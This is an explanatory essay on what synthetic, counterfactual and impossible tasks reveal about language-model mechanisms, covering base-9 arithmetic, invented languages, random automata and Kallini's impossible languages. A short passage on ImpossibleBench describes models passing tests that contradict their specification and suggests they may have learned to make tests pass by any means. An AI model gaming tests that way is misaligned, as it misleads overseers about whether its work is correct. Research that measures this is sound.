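# Testing language models on synthetic, counterfactual and impossible tasks: what the results show about general mechanisms

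## Made-up tasks and the step from a score to a mechanism

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and researchers usually measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, on which each model earns a score. A high score shows that a model gets the answers right, but it is harder to find out how, partly because training text comes mostly from the web and may have contained the same questions. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this data contamination and describe it as a problem for every test that uses public data.

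Some researchers therefore make up their own tasks. They invent languages, change one rule of a familiar task, or set problems that have no solution. Because they wrote the rules, they know exactly what a correct answer requires, and they can produce as many new items as they want. Made-up material is common in ordinary benchmarks too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found constructed tasks in 40.7% of them. A narrower group of experiments uses such material to try to work out the mechanism behind a score, meaning the computation inside a model that turns an input into an output.

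### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

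Training starts with a network whose weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, are random, so its output is nonsense. Developers then run the network over an enormous body of text. At each position, the training program compares the network's predicted probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

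The quantity that training pushes down is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Researchers call it surprisal:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | the tokens before w)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. If the next word in the example is "all", its surprisal is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.18 bits. If the next word is "that", its surprisal is about 3.64 bits. A token that the model predicted with certainty has a surprisal of zero.

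The perplexity of a text is the exponential of its average surprisal per token, using the same base as the logarithm. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose "all" does come next, and the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 and "your" 0.22. For the continuation "all the", the two surprisals are 1.18 and 0.38 bits, so the average is 0.78 bits and the perplexity is 2 to the power 0.78, about 1.7. For "all your", the average is 1.68 bits and the perplexity is about 3.2. A model that gave four tokens a probability of 1/4 each at every step, with the next token always among them, would have a perplexity of exactly 4.

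Perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a text, so a rule that affects only a few of them barely changes it. Researchers studying such a rule look at the surprisal of those tokens instead. Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing only models that split text into tokens in the same way.

Developers then train chatbots further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Both stages are forms of fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

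### Four kinds of test

Researchers build a synthetic task from explicit rules, so they know its structure exactly, and its items need not appear in any training text. Counting identical symbols is about as simple as such a task can be. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave models a run of one repeated symbol and asked how many symbols it contained. The task requires no knowledge of the world, and the prompt does not state the total.

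A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one rule changed. (The term is also used for reasoning about how events might have gone differently, which is not the sense here.) *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine. In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 47 is 82. In base 9 it is 83, because 5 + 7 is one nine plus 3, so the last digit is 3 and 1 is carried. A general procedure, which works for every case the rule covers, gives 83, while a narrow procedure, which works only under the conditions common in training text, is liable to give 82. The comparison works even if the model has seen base 9 before, as long as base 9 is much less common than base 10.

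An impossible language is an artificial language with rules that linguists believe no child could acquire naturally. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues made one from English by removing the endings of present-tense verbs and placing a singular or plural marker four words after the verb. "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf" followed by the singular marker. The rule is easy to state, but the linguist Tim Hunter said in Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (January 2025) that he knew of no human language with a rule like it. Linguists have no agreed definition of the boundary between possible and impossible languages. Kallini and colleagues don't offer one, but use examples they consider indisputably impossible.

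An unsolvable task is one that no correct answer or action can satisfy. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks from programming problems that come with a written specification and unit tests, which are short programs that check whether submitted code gives the right outputs. They altered the tests to contradict the specification. In their simplest illustration, the specification calls for a function that recognises prime numbers, but the altered test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. They instructed the models to put the specification first. Code that follows the specification must fail, so the ideal pass rate is zero, and every pass means that the model broke its instructions in some way.

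These tests differ in what their results must be compared with. A count is right or wrong by itself, but a base-9 score means little without the base-10 score, and the perplexity of an altered English must be compared with that of ordinary English. The contradictory code tests have no right answer, so researchers study how the model responds to them.

### Training a new model or prompting a finished one

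Researchers who want to study the learner train a new model from scratch. They take several copies of an untrained network, train each on a different language, and keep everything else the same. If the copy trained on English reaches a low perplexity sooner than the copy trained on a scrambled English, the gap cannot come from earlier practice, since neither copy had any. It must come from the way this kind of network responds to the two sets of data. The experiment with the displaced verb marker has this form. This design lets researchers control every word of the training text, but it takes a lot of computation, because each language needs several models to average out the effect of the random starting weights. Academic groups therefore tend to use small networks. Kallini and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

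In the other design, researchers prompt a finished model and score its reply, without changing its weights. The counting, base-9 and contradictory-test experiments all work this way, and the method is easy enough to run that Dai and Fan covered 205 models. Researchers can also use it to test the systems that people use, but they do not control how those systems were trained. For most commercial models, outsiders do not know what was in the training text, so a success may come from practice on similar items and a failure from the lack of it.

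Fine-tuning a finished model on made-up data falls between the two. The researcher controls the new data, but the model's earlier training also affects the result.

### Learner, finished model and product

The choice of design matters because "how the model works" can mean three different things. The first is inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner acquire some patterns more readily than others from equal data. The second is the mechanism in a finished model, which depends on that bias and on all the text the model has seen. The third is deployed behaviour, which is what a finished model does in ordinary use, with its instructions, tools and users.

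Training a network from scratch gives fairly direct evidence about that network's inductive bias. Using this evidence to explain the mechanism of a commercial model requires assuming that the bias survives in a much larger network trained on far more text. It may not, because a bias has most influence where the data leave several solutions open, and a large network trained on trillions of words may easily learn a pattern that a small one learns slowly from a modest amount of text. Inferring an architecture's bias from a finished model's performance is no safer. A model may add badly in base 9 simply because people seldom write in base 9, even if its architecture has no bias towards base 10.

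Predicting deployed behaviour from a mechanism requires assuming that the model relies on the same computation in ordinary use, which it may not. A chatbot with access to a programming tool can count a long list by writing a few lines of code, which hides the limits of its internal counting. Developers also place a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the user's input, so two products with identical weights can behave quite differently. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words, according to Jurafsky and Martin.

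Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the general point in a formula, M ∧ A → I. A measurement M together with assumptions A implies an inference I, and the more general the inference, the stronger the assumptions have to be. Take the base-9 case. The measurement is that a model gets fewer sums right in base 9 than in base 10. The inference is that it uses a narrow procedure. Between them stand the assumptions that the two sets of sums are about equally hard and that the model has taken in the changed rule. Wu and colleagues tested the latter with a comprehension check, a simple extra question, in this case which number follows a given one in base 9. (After 18 comes 20.)

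Psychologists call an assumption that connects a measurement to the property they want to infer a linking hypothesis. One example is the assumption that low surprisal at the displaced verb marker indicates that a model has acquired the rule. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a close match between model and human under one linking hypothesis can weaken or disappear under another.

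### Ways of checking the assumptions

Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, is often in doubt even for well-known benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. On tests of capability, two benchmarks with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as two with the same label. The tests may not measure the distinctions that the labels imply, or the abilities may be distinct but improve together from one model to the next. Rankings alone cannot rule out the second explanation.

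An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared two ways of testing word prediction. One measured the probability a model gave to the last word of a passage. The other asked the model which word was most likely to come next, which also required it to interpret a question. For this and three other abilities, models scored lower on the more demanding format, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. A model may therefore fail a test because of its format even when it has the ability being tested.

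Researchers can also study a model's internal state directly. They can fit a linear probe, which is a simple classifier or regression, to test whether a piece of information can be read from that state. In an intervention, they change the state to see whether the output changes too. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, used both methods on small open models. The smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, answered 8 when asked to count ten repetitions of the word "apple". Yet a probe recovered the length of such lists almost perfectly from nearly every layer. When Venkatesh switched off one block of the network close to the output, the wrong answer changed.

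Switching off a block gives stronger evidence than the probe does. The probe's test lists of repeated words varied only in length, so the position of the last word predicts the number as well as a running count would, and the probe may have picked up position. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what to conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. Switching off a block at least shows that the block contributes to the answer, though it doesn't by itself show what the block computes.

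### Three views and the questions that divide them

Researchers disagree about how much one can learn from made-up tasks. Some think unfamiliar tasks separate general procedures from memorised ones, so if changing only a rule lowers the score, part of the earlier success depended on familiarity. Others think impossible languages reveal a model's built-in preferences. This second view grew out of a dispute with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued with two co-authors in 2023 that language models master impossible languages as easily as possible ones and so have nothing to offer linguistics. Sceptics of both views reply that a score alone does not identify a mechanism, because different computations can produce the same score. They want researchers to state their assumptions and test them, if possible with interventions.

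These camps disagree on four questions. The first is what makes an impossible language hard for a model. A marker placed four words after the verb breaks with English in two ways. A speaker would have to count words to place it, and it stands far from the verb it belongs to. The difficulty could come from the counting or only from the loss of information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together. The second question is whether a drop in score on an altered task shows a narrow procedure or the added difficulty of following an unusual instruction at every step. The third is what a failure on an unsolvable task measures. A model whose code passes a contradictory test may have misread its instructions, or it may have learned in training to get tests to pass by any means. The fourth is whether results on synthetic tasks carry over to deployed models,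 which are larger than the networks researchers can afford to train and which work with tools and long instructions.

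## The case that unfamiliar tasks separate general procedures from memorised ones

A model that answers 27 + 62 with 89 may have learned to add, but it may also have seen that sum in its training text or learned a routine that works only in base 10. All three would produce the same answer, so a score on ordinary sums doesn't show which one the model used. Testing it on sums that weren't in its training text rules out remembered answers, but a routine that works only in base 10 would still get them right.

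Researchers who favour unfamiliar tasks look for questions on which memorisation and a general procedure give different answers. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, because the units add up to nine and carry one, which brings the next column to nine as well. A general procedure gives that answer, while a remembered decimal answer or a decimal routine gives 89. The same sum would be useless as a test in base 11, where the answer is still 89 because neither column reaches eleven.

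### A task and its world

Wu and colleagues gave this idea a simple notation. They treat a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a set of conditions w, which they call a world:

y = f_w(x)

For addition, x is the pair of numbers and w includes the base. The default world is the set of conditions behind most examples of the task in ordinary text, and a counterfactual world changes one of those conditions. For the input 27 and 62, f gives 89 in the default world and 100 in the base-9 world. The general method of adding column by column and carrying is the same in both.

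The researchers describe the task and the world in the prompt, then compare the model's answer with the correct one. If the two versions are equally hard, a lower score in the changed world means that part of the original score depended on the default conditions. Equal difficulty is hard to guarantee, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average.

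Wu and colleagues designed their comprehension checks to detect models that had not understood the changed rule. For arithmetic, they asked 200 next-number questions in each base. Half used numbers ending in the base's highest digit, which require a carry, and half used numbers ending in 0, which do not. A model that kept counting in base 10 when told to use base 9 would get the first half wrong and the second half right, so a score near 50% is not evidence of comprehension.

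### Eleven tasks with a changed rule

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2, all from the first half of 2023 and long since superseded. Besides addition, they used ten other tasks:

- predicting the output of programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0
- writing programs in that version of Python
- finding the subject and main verb of English sentences with a changed word order
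- drawing logical conclusions from premises that contradict common sense
- giving the coordinates of objects on a map with swapped or rotated directions
- writing code that draws an object upside down or on its side
- placing fingers for chords on a guitar or ukulele with retuned strings
- naming notes of famous melodies in a different key
- judging whether chess openings are legal after knights and bishops have swapped starting squares
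- completing sets in the card game SET under an altered rule.

Scores fell on nearly all of the altered tasks, often by a lot. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4 predicted program outputs correctly 73.5% of the time in ordinary Python and 24.8% in the altered version. In logic, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. It placed all the objects in a room correctly 98% of the time on the default map, but only 9% of the time when the researchers rotated the directions by 180 degrees, compared with about 17% for guessing. GPT-4 stated the new directions correctly in every one of those trials but usually failed to apply them.

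One exception was PaLM-2, which located objects with 95% accuracy when north and south were swapped, compared with 84% on the default map, when using step-by-step reasoning. Wu and colleagues point out that some graphics libraries measure the vertical axis upwards and others downwards, so the swapped map may have been familiar too.

The arithmetic results are the clearest, because Wu and colleagues tested several bases. For bases other than 10, they used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows.

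| Base | Sums, answered directly | Sums, step by step | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

Of the unfamiliar bases, GPT-4 did worse in 9 and 11 than in 8 and 16, even though 9 and 11 are closest to 10. Base 16 also needs six extra digits, written as letters, while base 11 needs only one. But bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, and the amount of practice in the training text explains this order better than difficulty alone.

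The other models did far worse outside base 10. Claude got 0.2% of base-9 sums right when answering directly, but it also scored only 47.5% on the comprehension check, about what a model would get by ignoring the instruction. GPT-3.5's failure in base 8 is more informative, because it passed 96.5% of the checks but got only 8.3% of the sums right.

### Why the result pointed both ways

Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as able to coexist along a continuum, rather than concluding that the models only recite. On most tasks the models did better than chance under changed conditions. GPT-4's 23.4% in base 9 is far above chance, and no decimal answer could have counted as correct. For most tasks, the models that did best under default conditions also did best under changed ones, and guitar chords that were easier in the standard tuning were also easier in altered tunings. This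 suggests that the two versions draw partly on the same skill.

Wu and colleagues also tested addition with longer numbers. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 fell from 98.2% for two digits to 83.4% for four. In base 16 it fell from 74.0% to 9.1%. They attribute this to memorisation, since extra digits should matter less to a model that has stored the answers. But stored answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, compared with 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. GPT-4 probably had a narrow procedure for carrying at ten, rather than a memorised table of sums, and could not reliably adapt it to carrying at sixteen.

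Worked examples closed much of the gap. After 16 of them, GPT-4 answered 99.9% of two-digit sums correctly in base 8, 88.4% in base 9, 86.9% in base 11 and 88.7% in base 16. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained in three of the bases and that the gains were levelling off. The improvement is just as important, because a model that could only carry at ten would have had to learn a new method from 16 examples. GPT-4 either did that or already had most of the method and needed help to apply it.

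### Invented languages without examples

The same design can be used to argue that a general skill exists. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) set out to refute a strong form of the claim that language models only repeat patterns. The term "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. On the strong view, everything a model writes can be explained by surface statistics, meaning patterns in how words or symbols occur near one another, regardless of what they mean.

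Zimmerman and colleagues described the rules of invented languages in plain English but gave no sample sentences, so a model could not copy the look of a sample without following the rule behind it. The rules also required text very unlike ordinary writing, so that a model relying on familiar patterns would tend to produce the wrong output. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, and Llama-3-70B, a base model not fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each of these five configurations produced 50 outputs per rule.

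One group of prompts tested whether a model simply echoes odd material from its prompt. Some prompts asked for an ordinary English story of about 20 sentences. Others asked for the same kind of story but also contained a list of rare letter pairs. A third set presented those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs made up a median of 0% of all letter pairs in the first condition, 0.2% in the second and 56.6% in the third. Qwen with reasoning and OLMo showed the same pattern. For these three models, the instruction to use the pairs had a much larger effect than their mere presence in the prompt, although the prompts differed in other ways too. Llama used slightly more rare pairs in the third condition than in the first, but its results in the second and third were statistically indistinguishable.

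Another rule required the models to follow every main verb with an irrelevant second verb marked with the ending "-qw". A stricter version required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first. Nearby verbs in English are usually related in meaning, so a model following familiar patterns would tend to break this rule. In all five configurations, the paired verbs were less similar in meaning under the stricter version, though the models varied in how reliably they added the ending.

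The translation rules were the most demanding. One combined about 15 constraints on vocabulary, word order, kinship terms and tense. In the source language, "-qw" marked the past and "-jx" the present, but in the target language "-jx" marked the past and "-qw" the future, so copying an ending changed the tense. All five configurations came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. A harder rule had about 17 constraints and required answers made largely of numerals and punctuation, with no characters in common with the prompt. On this rule, median similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched the answer key exactly.

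Those exact matches are the best evidence in the study. A model could satisfy the story rule by scattering rare letters through the text, but to translate correctly it has to preserve who owns what and when things happened while replacing the symbols that express them. Recall from training is unlikely. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 19 characteristic strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

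The strong view is that surface statistics are always enough to explain a model's output, so a single output that they cannot explain refutes it. The experiment by Zimmerman and colleagues was not designed to measure how often models produce such outputs. They selected several of the models for their expected performance and chose rules near the limit of what models could do, and the success rate would have been different with easier or harder rules. Their figures therefore can't be used to estimate how common abstraction is in ordinary use, where a model may rely on surface statistics much of the time. They add that success does not show how a model represents the rule internally.

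### Random automata

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, reversed Zimmerman and colleagues' setup by giving models examples without the rule. Their languages came from finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and are always in one of a fixed number of states. Each symbol sends the machine to a next state according to a fixed table, and the machine accepts the string if it finishes in an approved state. Gupta and colleagues generated machines at random with three states and three symbols, a, b and c, so well-known patterns were not favoured.

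In one of the two tasks, the prompt showed a string with a 1 after each symbol if the machine would accept the string up to that point, and a 0 if it would not. For a machine that accepts strings with an even number of a's, the string "abca" becomes "a0b0c0a1". The model saw 30 symbols and the first 29 results, and had to predict the last result. In the other task, it saw 30 accepted strings of ten symbols each and had to extend a new five-symbol beginning into a string the machine would accept.

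Gupta and colleagues compared the models with n-gram predictors, which are among the oldest and simplest language models. On the prediction task, a 6-gram predictor takes the last five characters, looks for the same five earlier in the prompt and predicts whatever usually came next. It does not represent states or rules, yet it got 93.5% of the predictions and 91.7% of the completions right. None of the 25 language models matched it, or even a 4-gram predictor, on either task. Their best scores were 88.7% on prediction, from the small open model Qwen 2.5-7B, and 82.8% on completion, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5, in its August 2025 version, scored 83.6% on prediction and 77.9% on completion. Always giving the more frequent answer would score 68.9% on prediction.

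Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned models of particular languages, but no general theory of language. One of their control experiments weakens that conclusion. When they told GPT-5 that the examples came from a three-state automaton and asked it to reason step by step, its prediction score rose to 96.7%, matching a brute-force search through every possible three-state machine. OpenAI's o3-mini, also trained to reason at length, rose from 74.7% to 92.4% when the prompt recast the problem as a walk through rooms with red or green walls. Models without such training gained little. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the task was not too hard for the reasoning models. GPT-5 could carry out the computation but did not infer it from the examples alone. The hint helped less with completion, where GPT-5's best score was 87.5%, below the 4-gram predictor's 89.6%.

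The n-gram comparison also complicates the contrast between rules and memory. An n-gram predictor uses only surface statistics, yet it outperformed the language models, so the models made poorer use of the local patterns in the prompt. Unlike base-9 arithmetic, the task also had no familiar wrong answer for them to fall back on. The failures show that the models did not infer the rule reliably, but they do not show which habit, if any, the models relied on instead.

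### Impossible events and unusual ones

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, by contrast, the errors have a clear direction. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) asked whether models give a higher probability to sentences about unusual events than to sentences about impossible ones. The sentences were in ordinary English or Mandarin. In one example, a car gets a parking ticket from "the explorer", which is odd but possible. In the other version, the ticket comes from "the brake", which is impossible because a brake is not alive. "Brake" is associated with cars and "explorer" is not, so word association favours the impossible sentence even though knowledge of what can happen favours the possible one.

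Michaelov and colleagues tested 35 base models, including members of the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen families, on 154 pairs of English sentences. The models trained on Mandarin also received 57 Mandarin pairs. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two sentences in a pair, rather than asking it questions. They also varied separately whether a word was possible and whether it was related to the context. In a sentence about who discovered the cure for a disease, "doctor" is typical, "guest" is possible but unrelated, "medication" is impossible but related, and "stamp" is impossible and unrelated.

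The models did very well when the possible sentence used a typical word. Llama-3-8B gave the possible sentence the higher probability in 98.1% of English pairs like "doctor" and "medication". The figure was 79.4% for pairs like "guest" and "stamp", where neither word fits the topic, and 31.0% for pairs like "guest" and "medication", below the 50% expected by chance. Mistral NeMo also scored 31.0% on this last comparison, and no model did better than chance on it in either language. In Pythia, a series of models built for studying training, performance on these pairs never rose above chance at any size from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, although it generally improved with size on the other comparisons.

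A score well below 50% is more informative than one near it, because a model with no relevant knowledge would be right about half the time. A model that is wrong in two cases out of three must be relying on a cue that favours the wrong answer. A statistical analysis of the English pairs confirmed that a word's association with the context affected the results, even after allowing for how common and how plausible the words were. Association is usually a good guide to the next word, so relying on it can look like knowledge of the world on tests where both lead to the same answer.

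The study tests only impossible events in which a lifeless thing does what only a living being can do. It also measures the probability a model gives to a piece of text, and a base model might give "brake" a high probability while a chatbot built from it would correctly deny that brakes issue tickets. Michaelov and colleagues chose base models because they wanted to study prediction rather than question answering. Their result shows that prediction relies on association in these cases, but it doesn't show what the same models could work out if asked.

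### What success and failure allow

If a model has only a narrow procedure, and the changed task offers no familiar route to the answer, the model should do no better than chance. If it does better, either its procedure is broader or the task does offer a familiar route. Researchers can rule out a familiar route with some confidence by choosing sums whose decimal answer is wrong under the changed rules, or by searching training corpora for the test material, but these checks can miss one. Wu and colleagues made some of their logic premises false by replacing one word with another, such as "dogs" with "headphones". They suspect that the logic scores may have stayed high because a model could change the word back and solve the familiar problem. Where no such route exists, even a modest number of correct answers is good evidence that the model can apply the stated rule to those cases.

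Researchers need successes across many kinds of case, including longer inputs and unfamiliar symbols, before they have evidence that a procedure is general. Scores fell when Zimmerman and colleagues switched from letters to numerals and punctuation, which shows that success with one set of symbols may not extend to another. Success also does not establish which of several possible computations produced the answers.

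A conclusion from failure needs more assumptions. Let G stand for "the model has a general procedure", U for "it uses that procedure on this prompt" and D for "the changed task is no harder than the original". S stands for success. Then:

G ∧ U ∧ D → S

If the model fails, at least one of G, U and D is false, and the failure alone does not show which. A comprehension check helps to test U, but only partly, since GPT-4 could state the rotated directions and still put the objects in the wrong places. Comparing several bases helps to test D. The type of error can also help, because an answer of 89 to the base-9 sum suggests that the model added in decimal out of habit. A random wrong number is less informative, since it could just as well come from a slip in a correct method.

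Failures still matter to anyone who relies on a model, because users seldom supply the hint that would have helped. They are evidence that the model does not apply a general procedure reliably, but much weaker evidence that it has none, because, as Wu and colleagues concede, nobody can rule out that a better prompt would close the gap. GPT-5, for example, predicted poorly when given only examples, which could have meant that it was unable to do the computation. Its success after it was given a description of the automaton showed that it could.

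## The case that impossible languages reveal a model's built-in preferences

Scores from a finished model such as GPT-4 reflect both its design and its training text, so researchers try to isolate a model's built-in preferences by training new networks on invented languages. Much of this work responds to Noam Chomsky, who holds that people are born with a universal grammar, an innate system that limits which languages they can learn.

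Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They consider this a serious flaw because they think an explanation has to rule things out, and a system that can learn any pattern cannot explain why human languages have the patterns they do. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reject that conclusion but illustrate the reasoning with Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles on circles he used to predict the motions of the planets. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so their fit does not show why planets move as they do.

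### Why both sides study ease of learning

Both sides accept that what a learner finds difficult is evidence about the learner. The linguist Tim Hunter told Quanta Magazine that if people are hardwired to learn certain things, they must also be hardwired not to learn others. A network that learned every language equally easily would have no such built-in preference.

The comparison works because altering a language need not make it harder to predict in principle. Suppose a rule r rearranges the tokens of each sentence s in a reversible way. Each altered sentence r(s) is then exactly as common in the new language as s is in English, so

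−log₂ P_new(r(s)) = −log₂ P_English(s)

The surprisals of a sentence's tokens add up to the negative log of the sentence's probability. Reversibly reordering the tokens changes neither that probability nor the number of tokens, so a predictor that knew both the original and the altered language perfectly would have the same perplexity on each. If a real network does worse on the altered text, the cause must lie in how it learns.

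A network, however, has to learn the rule from a limited amount of text, whereas a perfect predictor already has it. Almost any learner would take longer to learn a complicated rule than a simple one. A gap therefore shows that the network learns some patterns more easily than others, but much of the disagreement is about whether this preference is specific to language, and it may not be.

### The recurrent-network experiment

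Chomsky and his co-authors linked their claim to a study of a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory of it forward. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, trained copies of this network on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia and on three altered versions of the same text. In each version they inserted a marker, shown here as #, at a random point in the sentence and changed what came next:

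- In the reversed version, the remaining words run backwards. "The man whose dog barks likes apples" becomes "The man whose dog # apples likes barks".
- In the repeated version, a randomly chosen word appears 23 times before the sentence resumes.
- In the shuffled version, a fixed random list supplies a substitute for every remaining word. The example becomes "The man whose dog # and copy Simpson".

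The researchers then tested whether each network favoured the verb form that matched the subject in number. They put the marker just before the verb, so the network had to retain the subject's number across the break. In the repeated version they made the test harder by repeating the wrong form of the verb, as in "The dog # bark bark ... bark barks". To answer correctly, the network had to predict where the repetition would stop.

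The network trained on ordinary English chose the correct form 79.3% of the time. Accuracy was also 79.3% on the reversed version, 75.6% on the shuffled version and 73.2% on the repeated version. None of the differences was statistically significant. Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the network lacks a bias towards the kinds of grammar found in human languages.

Their experiment could easily have missed a modest bias. They averaged over only a few training runs, and the standard error for the repeated version was 4.6 percentage points. They also measured only one grammatical skill, and only at the end of training, so they could not tell whether the networks had learned it more slowly from the altered text.

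Mitchell and Bowers went beyond accuracy and examined which weights the network relied on. For a given sentence opening, they took the difference D between the network's scores f for the singular and plural verb:

D = f(barks, the dog) − f(bark, the dog)

They then calculated the gradient g of D, a list of numbers showing how strongly a small change in each weight would affect D. To compare two predictions, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

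sim(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

A value near 1 means that both predictions depend on the same weights in the same way, and a value near 0 means that they depend on different weights. In the network trained on the reversed version, the value was typically about 0.7 for an ordinary sentence and its partly reversed counterpart, and close to 0 for two unrelated ordinary sentences.

Mitchell and Bowers saw this as a sign of non-humanlike learning, because experiments suggest that people use different mental resources for natural and unnatural rules. But the comparison is uneven because a sentence and its reversed counterpart share most of their words and the verb being predicted, while two unrelated sentences do not. This overlap probably accounts for part of the high score.

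### Twelve altered versions of English

Chomsky's claim was about programs like ChatGPT, which are transformers. In this newer design, each token can draw directly on information from every earlier one. Julie Kallini, then starting graduate school at Stanford, set out to repeat the test on transformers. She told Quanta Magazine that many people around her were betting that a transformer could learn anything.

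Kallini and colleagues started from BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words meant to approximate the amount of language a child encounters. They altered it in 12 ways and made three control versions close to ordinary English. The table shows what happens to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2's tokenizer splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so a rule that moves tokens can separate these pieces. R is a marker used in the Reverse languages, and S marks a singular verb in the Hop languages.

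| Language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NoShuffle (control) | ordinary English | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| LocalShuffle | the same reordering within each group of 3 tokens (other versions use 5 or 10) | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| EvenOddShuffle | every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| DeterministicShuffle | one fixed random order for each sentence length (three versions) | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
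| NondeterministicShuffle | a new random order for every sentence | cleans He messy books he lf very . his |
| NoReverse (control) | R at a random position | He cleans his very messy books R he lf . |
| PartialReverse | tokens after R run backwards | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| FullReverse | the whole sentence runs backwards | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| NoHop (control) | S directly after the verb | He clean S his very messy books he lf . |
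| TokenHop | S four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| WordHop | S four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

The controls keep the comparisons fair. NoReverse includes the random marker even though none of its text is reversed, so the marker's unpredictability affects all three Reverse languages equally. NoHop uses the same verb markers as the other Hop languages and differs only in where it places them. Kallini and colleagues also filtered all three Hop languages to remove sentences that ended too soon after the verb to fit the displaced marker.

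Kallini and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-2 small on each language, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training text. Each copy trained for 3,000 steps, going through its text 10 to 12 times. Training took about 24 hours per copy and 1,800 hours in total. They predicted that the models trained on the more natural languages would reach lower perplexity in fewer steps.

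### The order of difficulty

Perplexity on 10,000 test sentences differed clearly between the languages after about 500 training steps. Among the Shuffle languages, the random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the three shuffles with a fixed order for each sentence length. The local shuffles came next, with lower perplexity for smaller groups. LocalShuffle with groups of three and EvenOddShuffle came closest to ordinary English, which had the lowest perplexity throughout.

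Each DeterministicShuffle model also predicted its own word order better than those of the other shuffles, so the models had learned something about these arbitrary orders as well as which words are common. The ranking stayed the same when Kallini and colleagues changed how quickly the learning rate rose at the start of training. Their main findings also held for models without positional encodings, the signals that give a transformer each token's position.

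The gaps for the other two families were much smaller. Both Reverse languages were close to their control, and Kallini and colleagues call the differences among the Hop languages "quite minimal". A small gap is to be expected in the Hop languages because the rule affects only the verb markers. That reason doesn't apply to the Reverse languages, since reversal changes the context of a large share of the tokens.

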